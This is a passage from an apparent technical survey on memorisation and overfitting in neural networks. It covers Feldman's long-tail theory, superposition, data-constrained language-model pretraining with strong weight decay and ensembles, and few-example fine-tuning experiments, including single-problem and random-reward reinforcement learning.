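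Feldman calculated how much error a method adds if it doesn't store examples from rare subgroups. Suppose there are n = 50,000 examples and 50,000 possible subgroups, and the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subgroup, and each of these subgroups makes up 0.47/n of future data on average. With ten equally common classes, a method that guesses the labels of these subgroups gets 90% of them wrong. This adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to the lowest achievable error of about 15%.

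Feldman's argument for memorisation also explains why a good method will memorise some wrong labels. If a subgroup has only one example, there are no similar examples to check its label against, and memorising it is usually the right choice if most labels are correct. In a well-represented subgroup, comparing a wrong label with the others can expose it, and memorising it can do harm. The argument is therefore strongest when most labels are correct and the dataset has many subgroups with only one example, as small datasets often do.

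To make the claim testable, Feldman defined how far a network memorises a label:

memorisation = chance of getting the example right after training with it − chance after training without it

If the network gets an example right 95% of the time when the example is in the training set and 10% of the time when it isn't, the example scores 0.85. Averaged over possible datasets, the mean score of the training examples equals the generalisation gap. The small Inception network's 14-point gap on CIFAR-10 therefore corresponds to a mean score of about 0.14.

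Computing the score directly would take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated it in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared those trained on a given image with those that were not. On ImageNet, about 32% of training images scored at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random, so the memorised images were only slightly more useful than average.

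A more specific test gave stronger evidence. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on one test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, 774 of which were paired with only one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.1% to 45.4%. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and nearly all of the loss came from the same 888 images.

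Some of this benefit exists only because the test set partly repeats the training set, an accident of how people collected the photographs. When a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. But more than 80% of the effects were smaller, and those pairs mostly showed similar-looking objects in unrelated photographs.

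Feldman also points to networks trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the result. One such network classified 82.7% of house numbers correctly, compared with 92.8% for the same network without the restriction. The noise that privacy methods add could account for part of the difference. If the argument is right, measures that limit memorisation will reduce accuracy most on rare subgroups, such as patients with an unusual condition.

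*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that studies of images and language support the theory, but that it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, suggesting that memorised rare examples can also help with new combinations of their features.

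### Keeping the rule and the exceptions

English speakers can form the past tense of a new verb by adding "-ed", and they also know that "go" becomes "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, studied when a single model can both learn a rule and memorize exceptions. In their setup, most training labels follow a linear rule, and a share ε of them are random "facts". During training, the facts look exactly like label noise, but a good model must recall them as well as apply the rule to new examples.

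A linear model can't do both well. If it learned the rule perfectly, it would get half of the facts wrong, because their labels have nothing to do with the rule. Models with spare capacity can do much better. Farné and colleagues analysed kernel regression, which corresponds here to an infinitely wide network that trains only its last layer. Its performance depends on two numbers. One, a, is the strength of the linear part, which can represent the rule, and the other, b, is the strength of the non-linear part, which can store facts. With squared error, the ridge penalty that gives the best predictions on new examples is

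a(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − b

or zero if this is negative. With 10% facts, the first term is 0.94a. If b is also 0.94a, the best penalty is zero, and the model recalls every fact without making its predictions any worse. If b is smaller, the model needs a penalty to predict well, and the penalty makes it forget some facts. If b is larger, it recalls everything but applies the rule less accurately. The part that stores facts does the work of a ridge penalty, much as the many weak directions do in benign overfitting.

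With 10% facts and about 2.2 examples per input dimension, the balanced model gets 20.8% of new cases wrong, while the best possible predictor of the rule gets 20.1% wrong. The difference grows with more data. The kernel model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so it needs four times as many examples to halve its error, whereas the best possible predictor needs only twice as many.

Farné and colleagues also tested networks that learn their own features. The networks were trained to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 photographs, but 1,228 of the 6,144 training images showed cars with random "cat" or "dog" labels. They trained each network, froze everything except the last layer, and refitted that layer with different ridge penalties. At the penalty that worked best on new cats and dogs, a two-layer network no longer reproduced the labels of some cars. A four-layer network predicted better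 and still reproduced every car's label at its best penalty. The experiment doesn't establish that depth alone made the difference. Cars also look quite unlike cats and dogs, so these exceptions are probably easier to separate from the rule than a mislabelled cat would be.

### What memorised examples look like inside a network

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of networks small enough to draw. Each input had 10,000 features, with only about ten active at a time. The network had to compress each input to two numbers and then reconstruct it from them. Two numbers can't hold 10,000 features accurately, but a network can represent more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

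The network represents each training example with two numbers, which can be plotted as a point on a plane. With few examples, these points formed the corners of a regular polygon, one corner per example, while the directions for the 10,000 features had no clear arrangement. With many examples, the directions for five features pointed to the corners of a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other features. At intermediate numbers of examples, neither pattern was clear and the test loss peaked. This is double descent, and it occurred without any false labels in the data.

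Two outside researchers reproduced the main results. One of them, Adam Jermyn, also investigated what determines when the network switches from storing examples to learning features. Changing the weight decay made no difference, but making features rarer delayed the switch. Networks began to learn features once each had appeared about ten times in the training set, which takes roughly 10,000 examples when a feature is active in one example in a thousand. The pattern was less tidy in networks with more hidden units.

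Repeating an example can bring memorisation back. In one of Jermyn's experiments, a single example appeared five times in a training set of 30,000. The network learned four features and represented the repeated example at the fifth corner of the pentagon.

Henighan and colleagues expected their account of memorisation to be too simple for real networks. Feldman and Zhang's experiments on CIFAR-100 show that stored examples can be hard to locate in such networks. Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all the images, froze every layer but the last, and retrained that layer on random subsets. Only 38 images then had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained the whole network on each subset. Most of the memorisation had already happened in the earlier layers, which had moved the unusual images close to ordinary ones of the same class.

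## Do larger language models overfit when text is scarce?

A language model trained on the same text many times can keep learning patterns from it, but it can also start to memorise the text itself. With the settings developers normally use, larger models overfit sooner than smaller ones. With stronger regularisation, larger models still need fewer passes over the text but predict new text better.

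Developers used to have little reason to worry about overfitting, because they had more text than they had the computing power to train on. That is changing because computing power for pretraining is growing about fourfold a year, while web text is growing about 3%, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). Text is even scarcer in mathematics, programming and less widely written languages.

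A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the same as a classifier's, averaged over tokens. A loss of 3.75 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of 2.4% for the correct token, and a loss of 3.43 corresponds to 3.2%. All the losses below are for held-out text, but they are not comparable between studies, which use different text and tokens.

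### What a second pass is worth

Developers often choose a model's size with the Chinchilla scaling law,

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the uncertainty that no model can remove. The law assumes that every token is new.

In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues extended it to repeated text by replacing D with a smaller, effective number of tokens. With U unique tokens and R extra epochs after the first, this is

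effective tokens = U(1 + R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

The constant R\* sets how quickly repetition loses its value. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) estimated it at about 7.8 for models with standard weight decay. At that value, four epochs on 100 million tokens are worth 349 million new tokens, and 16 epochs are worth 763 million. Further epochs can't raise the total above about 875 million.

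Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating text for up to about four epochs is nearly as good as using new text. Their formula discounts further repetition and, similarly, excess parameters, so either can become useless but never harmful. In practice, too many epochs make the loss rise. Kim and colleagues note that the 2023 study acknowledged this problem and excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting the formula.

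### Thirty times the usual weight decay

Kim and colleagues trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same 200 million tokens of web text to find out how well a model can do when text is the only constraint. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 200 million tokens is enough for a model with only 10 million parameters.

They started with the standard weight decay of 0.1. For every model, they tuned the number of epochs and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Even so, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one. Making a model ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1.

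They then tuned the weight decay as well. These were the best settings:

| Parameters | Weight decay | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

For the two larger models, the best weight decay is about 30 times the standard value. Each training step shrinks every parameter by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. At the 1.4-billion model's peak learning rate of 0.001, that fraction is 0.32% instead of 0.01%. At that rate, a parameter that doesn't help fit the text would halve in about 220 steps instead of about 6,900.

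With these settings, the loss fell with every increase in size. It closely followed

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions. The formula gives about 3.47 for the 1.4-billion model, so even an infinitely large model would improve on it by only about 0.04. The best loss with standard weight decay was 3.75. The steady improvement agrees with the theory for linear regression, in which a well-tuned ridge penalty removes the double descent peak.

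The larger models had more than enough capacity to memorise the training set. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the 1.4-billion-parameter model could store about 5 billion bits, while a model with a loss of 3.43 could compress the whole training set to about 1 billion bits. Strong weight decay made this spare capacity harmless without removing any parameters.

### Averaging several models

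Ensembles lowered the loss further. Kim and colleagues trained several models separately, each from a different random start and with the text in a different order, and averaged their scores for each possible next token. As they added more 300-million-parameter models, the loss approached 3.34. With just three, it was already below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

A large ensemble works best when its members train for more epochs and with less weight decay than would be best for a single model. Each member overfits more, but averaging cancels many of their errors, as in a random forest. Tuning these settings for the ensemble lowered the loss limit for 300-million-parameter models to 3.27. Making the members larger as well lowered it to an estimated 3.17.

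The last figure is an extrapolation from other extrapolations. Kim and colleagues estimated the limit for an ensemble with infinitely many members at each of four model sizes, then extrapolated those four limits to larger models. But they did train an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, and the standard method would need nearly four times as much text to match it.

An ensemble takes a lot of compute to use because every member has to run. To avoid most of this computation, Kim and colleagues had eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on the generated and real text together. It reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained only on real text, and kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. When the generated text came from just one 300-million-parameter model, a new model of the same size trained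 on that text and the real text still reached about 3.43.

The language models gave more correct answers as well as reaching a lower loss. On three multiple-choice tests, the best ensemble beat the best model with standard weight decay by more than 9% on average. The improvement therefore went beyond reducing overconfidence, which is all that temperature scaling did for the image classifiers.

Kim and colleagues also continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens with the original settings averaged 39.2%. Extra weight decay did not help here, so it does not always help models that have already trained on a lot of text.

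### A penalty for repetition

Lovelace and colleagues proposed a formula in which repetition can do harm. They kept the Chinchilla law, counted repeated tokens as if they were new, and added a penalty:

penalty = P × R × N/U

As before, R is the number of extra epochs, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. The constant P measures how badly a given training method overfits. Doubling N raises the penalty as much as halving U does, but the effects on the loss differ because a larger model can also learn more.

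The table applies their fitted constants to a model with 250 million parameters, trained for eight epochs on 200 million unique tokens. The three middle columns give the parts of the loss with standard weight decay, excluding E, which adds about 1.84. The strong setting is a weight decay of 1.0.

| | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Penalty | Total, standard decay | Total, strong decay |
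|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 3.27 | 3.22 |
| Twice the parameters | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 3.35 | 3.15 |
| Half the text | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 3.68 | 3.45 |

With standard weight decay, doubling the model's size lowers the loss by 0.12 because the model can learn more, but adds 0.20 to the penalty, so the loss rises overall. With strong weight decay, doubling the size lowers the loss. In both cases, halving the text is much worse for the loss than doubling the model's size.

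The difference comes from P, which falls about 70%, from 0.023 with standard weight decay to 0.007 with strong weight decay. Switching to a more heavily filtered collection of text changed P by only 5%. In these experiments, overfitting depended much more on the training method than on how carefully the text was filtered.

The simple formula is only approximate. A version with four constants fits better and gives a penalty of 0.135 instead of 0.20 for the starting point above. In that version, with standard weight decay, doubling the model's size multiplies the penalty by about 2.5, and halving the text multiplies it by about 1.8.

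When models saw each token only once, however, strong weight decay gave a higher loss at every computing budget. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 3.0 made P 29 times smaller but raised the estimate of E from 1.84 to 2.79. The best setting therefore depends on how often the text repeats.

Lovelace and colleagues tested the formulas by using each one to choose a model size and number of epochs for the same compute budget. They trained all three models on 500 million unique tokens with standard weight decay. The Chinchilla law gave 700 million parameters and ten epochs, Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gave 950 million and seven, and the new formula gave 2.2 billion and three. The models' perplexities were 20.4, 19.3 and 17.7, respectively. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Even with standard weight decay, a larger model can do better if it trains for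 fewer epochs.

This seems to contradict Muennighoff and colleagues, who advised using computing power for more epochs rather than larger models. Lovelace and colleagues trace that advice to a formula with constants borrowed from another study. When they refitted the formula to Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs, the result also favored larger models.

Training for fewer epochs helps only up to a point. With 250 million unique tokens and standard weight decay, doubling the second-largest computing budget raised the perplexity slightly, from 22.9 to 23.1, even though the formula gave a larger model trained for only two epochs. With strong weight decay, the same doubling lowered the perplexity from 21.7 to 20.3.

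### Learning from masked text

Some researchers had proposed using diffusion language models when text is scarce. Ordinary language models predict each token from the ones before it. Diffusion models learn to fill in tokens hidden at random positions, which change with each pass over the text. Earlier studies had found that diffusion models did better than ordinary ones when trained repeatedly on the same text.

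Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, suspected that weak regularisation had put the ordinary models at a disadvantage. They compared the two kinds on 100 million unique tokens:

| Training | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard weight decay | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, standard weight decay | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
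| Ordinary, well regularised | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, well regularised | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

At 257 million parameters, the diffusion model's reported loss was 0.28 lower than its competitor's with standard weight decay, but 0.06 higher once both models were well regularised. Most of its earlier advantage had come from poor tuning of the competitor. The 0.06 difference doesn't prove that diffusion is worse, because the loss reported for a diffusion model is only an upper limit on its true loss.

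The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of weight decay. Xu and colleagues tuned the learning rate, number of epochs and weight decay of the well-regularised ordinary models, but carried only the new weight decay over to the diffusion models. Diffusion also took far more computation. With standard weight decay, the 257-million-parameter diffusion model reached its lowest loss at epoch 483, while the best number of epochs for the ordinary model was eight.

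Diffusion models overfit too. With standard weight decay, the largest one in the table performs worst. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* that the best number of epochs is roughly proportional to U^0.39/N^0.55, where U is the amount of text and N is the size of the model. Doubling the model's size cuts the best number of epochs by about a third, and halving the text cuts it by about a quarter.

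Masking can still help an ordinary model. Xu and colleagues trained models on the normal text and, with less weight, on a copy with up to half of the tokens hidden. In the copy, the model still predicted each token from the ones before it, but some of those were missing, so it couldn't rely as much on the exact wording of a passage. Adding masking to strong weight decay lowered the average loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317, but lowered that of a 72-million-parameter model by only 0.006. With 200 to 400 million unique tokens, they estimate that masking helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text.

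The evidence that masking improves answers is weaker. The 1.4-billion-parameter model's score on BoolQ, a test of yes-no questions, rose from 45% to 55%, but random guessing would score about 50%. Most of the other changes were small.

### Why scarce text costs larger models more

In the Chinchilla law, size and text contribute separate terms, so the benefit of extra text should be the same for every model. Xu and colleagues found that it grows with model size, even with well-tuned weight decay. They proposed a formula that combines the two limits:

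loss = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The first term inside the brackets dominates when the model is small, and more text then changes the loss little because the model lacks the capacity to use it. As the model grows, the second term comes to dominate, until the loss depends almost entirely on the amount of text. The constant ρ sets how sharply the loss changes from one limit to the other.

For an infinitely large model, the fitted formula gives a loss of 3.31 with 100 million tokens and 2.83 with 400 million. The real 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens was already within about 0.04 of the 3.31 limit. It had the lowest loss of the five sizes tested on that amount of text, so these results don't mean that large models do worse than small ones when text is scarce. However, more text would also have reduced its loss the most.

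### Fewer epochs but a lower loss

Experiments from autumn 2026 show more clearly how larger models can overfit sooner and still do better. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models of three sizes on 1 billion unique tokens, tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs, and varied the number of text sequences in each batch.

| Parameters | Best number of epochs, batches of 64 | Loss, batches of 64 | Loss, batches of 512 |
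|---|---|---|---|
| 153 million | 112 | 3.332 | 3.416 |
| 474 million | 32 | 3.093 | 3.136 |
| 1.5 billion | 20 | 2.977 | 3.124 |

The largest model reached its best loss in less than a fifth as many epochs as the smallest, but that loss was much lower. Increasing the model from 474 million to 1.5 billion parameters lowered the loss by 0.116 with small batches, but by only 0.012 with batches of 512, a more usual size. Smaller batches make each step noisier, which probably acts as regularisation. With batches of 64, a weight decay of 0.3 remained best throughout, so very strong weight decay is not the only way to benefit from a larger model.

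Rearranging the documents into new sequences every epoch also helped. Combined with two changes to how the model handles its table of tokens, this lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's loss to 2.946 and raised its best number of epochs from 20 to 32.

Chai and Xiong (2026) explain in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* why earlier studies seemed to disagree about the effect of model size. They trained models without weight decay or dropout. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about four for a 2-billion-parameter model. When they instead gave every model 2.5 unique tokens of web text per parameter, the best number stayed at around four from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. A larger model therefore tolerates less repetition only if it has less text per parameter. The four epochs that Muennighoff and colleagues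 recommended suit some combinations of model size and text, but are not a general limit.

Chai and Xiong also found that code tolerates less repetition than prose, and that the order of the repetitions matters. A model that went through each portion of the text several times in a row predicted new text much worse than one that returned to each portion once per epoch. Yet its loss on new text was nearly the same as its loss on text it had already seen. A small generalisation gap can therefore accompany poor predictions, as it did with the classifiers that learned to detect water.

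Tuning every large model separately would be very expensive. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, therefore fitted a rule to many small runs:

best weight decay ∝ N^0.40 × (number of epochs)^0.66 / U^0.87

By this rule, doubling the model's size increases the weight decay needed by about 32%, and halving the amount of text increases it by about 83%. On 100 million unique tokens, a method with fixed weight decay reached a loss of 3.35, then got worse as the computing budget grew. Adjusting the weight decay and adding ensembles brought the loss below 3.20.

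However, without ensembles, the loss eventually rose again even with adjusted weight decay, though at a higher level of compute. Baron and colleagues suggest this may be because the rules had to predict settings for much larger models or many more epochs than they had tested. With ensembles, their formula allocated most additional compute to training more models instead of larger ones, and the loss kept falling. So although Kim and colleagues' losses fell steadily up to 1.4 billion parameters, they might not keep falling for much larger models, especially if it isn't practical to tune each one.

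All these models are small by current standards. Kim and colleagues and Xu and colleagues trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and Chai and Xiong went up to 2 billion. Lovelace and colleagues fitted their formula to models of up to about 1 billion parameters and at most 16 epochs, although they also tested its recommendations on a few models of up to 5 billion. The repeated text ranged from tens of millions of tokens to a few billion. Some of the methods would also be hard to use at larger scales. Small batches require many sequential training steps, and Min estimates by extrapolation that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens could take more than 20 years to approach its best loss this way.

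## What happens when a large pretrained model is fine-tuned on few examples?

People with only a few hundred documents usually fine-tune a pretrained language model rather than train one from scratch. The pretrained parameters already handle most of the task, so the examples only have to select among abilities the model has. Choosing one of a thousand ways of answering takes only about ten bits of information, which a small dataset can easily supply. This fits the finding that fine-tuning can work even when the parameters can change along only a few hundred random directions. But a large model can still memorise the examples, and it usually does.

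### Perplexity rises while accuracy holds

Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 to 100,000 worked solutions to maths problems. They mostly used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains only pairs of much thinner matrices, whose products are added to selected weight matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a pair of width 16 contains about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original.

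Ruan and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.000002 to 0.0005 and tested the model on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. At the higher rates, perplexity on the test solutions fell at first and then climbed, while the share of correct final answers stayed about the same. A lower rate only delayed this. At 0.00002, perplexity had reached 16 after 20 epochs, but accuracy was still above 70%. They call this over-memorisation.

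Image classifiers trained from scratch also showed a rising loss with steady accuracy, because of overconfidence. In maths, perplexity can also rise because a problem can have several correct solutions, and perplexity measures only how well the model predicts the one in the test set. Each training step raises the probability of the next token in the training solution and lowers that of every alternative, so the model concentrates its probability on one way of solving a problem. If the test solution uses a different method, perplexity goes up even when the model's answer is right.

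The same pattern appeared with only 300 training examples, from a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA. Perplexity rose from 4.5 after two epochs to 40.5 after ten, while accuracy went from 21.6% to 25.0%. Guessing among the four possible answers would also get 25%, so this result is weak evidence about whether the model kept any skill. Programming gives better evidence. After training on 10,000 examples, perplexity more than doubled between epochs two and ten, but the share of test problems solved rose from 47% to 51%.

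To test whether over-memorisation is harmful, Ruan and colleagues compared two versions of the Llama model from the same training run, which used 100,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.0002.

| | After 3 epochs | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| GSM8K accuracy with a harmless sentence added (%) | 74.1 | 72.4 |
| Average accuracy on six other maths and science tests (%) | 60.2 | 58.1 |
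| Variety of wording across answers (higher is more varied) | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.145 | 0.204 |

The later version scores slightly higher on GSM8K, but adding sentences such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together" lowered its accuracy more than the earlier version's. These accuracy differences are only about two points, so chance could explain part of them. The loss of variety is larger and also appeared in two other model families. It matters to anyone who samples several answers and keeps the best, because the earlier version was more likely to get at least one right with three or more attempts per problem.

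It can be hard to decide when to stop fine-tuning. In one comparison, validation accuracy was best at epoch 9 and validation perplexity at epoch 2. The epoch 9 model was 1.3 points better than the epoch 2 model on problems like those in the training set and 2.7 points worse on others. Averaging the parameter changes from epochs 3 and 10 worked better than either version alone, scoring 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4% on the six other tests.

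Ruan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The larger models started with lower test perplexity and generally gave more correct answers, but their perplexity then rose faster. Similarly, when models are pretrained on repeated text, larger ones reach their best loss in fewer epochs.

### Memorisation by method and model size

How much a model memorises depends heavily on which parameters training can change. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a membership inference attack, which guesses whether a text was in the training set. The simplest version guesses yes if the model's loss on the text is low. The attack's score is the probability that a random training text has a lower loss than a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

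The table gives scores after five epochs on about 22,000 short passages from Wikipedia. Prompt tuning freezes the whole model and learns a few vectors that act like extra words at the start of the input.

| Model | Parameters | Full fine-tuning | Last layer only | LoRA | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| GPT-2 Large | 762 million | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
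| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 | 1 billion | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 |

With full fine-tuning, the attack barely worked on the smallest GPT-2 and was almost always right on the largest. With LoRA, it detected nothing except in the 7-billion-parameter model, and with prompt tuning it detected nothing at any size. Hou and colleagues suggest that learned prompts mostly redirect the model's attention towards abilities it already has, without changing how it relates the words of a text to one another.

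Some of the difference may be due to the learning rate. Every method used the same one, but methods that adjust few parameters usually need a higher rate, so they may have learned less. On the Wikipedia passages, prompt tuning still gave Llama 2 a slightly lower validation perplexity than LoRA did (8.0 against 8.3), but it did worse on the more specialised task of turning structured facts into sentences (1.72 against 1.52).

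A model can have a low loss on a text without being able to reproduce it word for word. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) used a stricter test in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned models on up to 5,000 examples, gave them 12 to 20 tokens from a training example, and checked whether the models reproduced the next 20 exactly. On average, Pythia 2.8B did so for 12.2% of examples, Pythia 12B for 21.8%, and Llama 3 70B for 25.7%.

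Much of this memorisation happened in the first few epochs, often well before validation perplexity or the task score reached its best value. Ordinary early stopping therefore doesn't prevent the model from memorising some private text.

Slack and Al Moubayed found that models usually gave an early warning of memorisation by reproducing runs of four to six tokens from a passage before they could recite it. Stopping fine-tuning when the average overlap reached 20% cut memorisation in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia from 21.8% to 9.8%, but left the task score about 8% below its best. Penalising overconfident predictions of such runs worked better, cutting memorisation to 6.5% and leaving the score about 4% below its best.

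### Training on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model pretrained heavily on mathematics, on a single problem. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Fine-tuning it on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same accuracy.

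They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and a program checks only the final answer. The model makes eight attempts at a time. Training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to

(score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If seven attempts are right and one is wrong, each right one gets +0.4 and the wrong one −2.6. If all eight are right, they all get zero and nothing changes.

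One of the problems that worked well concerns the wind on a sail. The pressure is proportional to the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed, and the solver has to find a speed, which comes to the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7. The model could nearly solve this before training, answering 12.7 in 58% of attempts. (The official answer was 12.8, which is slightly wrong, but correcting it made little difference.)

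The model had nearly mastered its training problem within 100 steps, but its test accuracy kept rising. With the problem used for the main result, average accuracy on six maths tests rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the continued improvement to a term in the training objective that rewards varied output. This term causes occasional mistakes, so some groups of attempts still include a wrong one to learn from. Weight decay made almost no difference, which suggests that the late improvement isn't grokking.

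The model eventually overfit the sail problem, after about 1,400 steps and 1.4 million attempts. Its solutions to that problem became a jumble of several languages with the correct calculation somewhere inside, but its solutions to the test problems stayed readable, and 74% of those on MATH500 were correct.

Wang and colleagues used scores on the test problems to choose which version of each model to report, which slightly inflates the results. They also had to train on all 1,209 candidate problems first to rank them. But the choice of problem mattered less than one might expect, since 12 of the 14 problems they trained on individually raised MATH500 accuracy by at least 28 points.

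Their own control experiments suggest that the problem itself taught the model rather little.

| What Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B received | MATH500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0 |
| The sail problem and a solution in its prompt, with no training | 59.0 |
| Training that rewarded only varied output, for 20 steps | 63.4 |
| Training on the sail problem, rewarding any answer in the required format | 65.4 |
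| Training on the sail problem, rewarding the official answer | 72.8 |
| Training on 1,209 problems, rewarding the official answers | 73.6 |

Before this training, the model put its final answer in the required box only 60% of the time, and it often repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Most of the gain came from correcting these faults. The rise from 65.4% to 72.8% is harder to explain this way, and is the best evidence that the model also reasoned better. On Llama-3.2-3B, which repeated itself less, the sail problem raised accuracy only from 40.8% to 45.8%, though training on all 1,209 problems did no better. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) later found that training on one well-chosen maths problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology.

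### Random rewards

A model may not need correct answers to improve. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points. Accuracy rose by 24.1 points when they rewarded wrong answers, 26.0 with the single-problem method, and 29.1 with correct rewards on the full training set. A large gain on this model and this test is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the training problems.

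Shao and colleagues trace the effect to a rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability, typically to 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches the upper limit at 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the rule doesn't restrict its increases. Even random rewards could then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. One useful tendency of this model was to reason by writing computer code, and the share of answers that did so rose from about 65% to over 90%, according to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

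In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It completed none of the problems from a test published after its release. They then generated new arithmetic problems and trained the model on 700 of them. Correct rewards improved its performance steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and reversing the correct rewards quickly ruined its performance.

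The starting scores may also have been too low. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain only brought the model up to what it already scored without the experiments' chat format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, it should at least beat putting a few examples in the prompt, which requires no training. The single-problem method beats prompting by a wide margin on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only by 79.2% to 75.4% on the 7-billion-parameter model when the prompt includes the sail problem.

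Contamination doesn't seem to explain everything. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, and calculate that the bias from limiting updates is too weak to teach a model anything by itself. They argue that the limit makes the model's output less varied, which sometimes helps. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of contamination in the newer Qwen3-8B but none in Llama or OLMo. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and limits. It also warns that a test older than the model can make any reward look useful.

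Wu and colleagues' results make MATH500 a poor test of whether training on the sail problem merely helped the model recall what it had already memorized. They don't show that this happened, because the experiments tested random and wrong rewards, not training on a single problem.

### Tasks that pretraining did not cover

In all these experiments, the pretrained model could already do part of the task. That would explain why so few examples were enough, and why wrong or random rewards sometimes worked almost as well as correct ones. So the results can't show how many examples a model needs to learn an ability it lacks.

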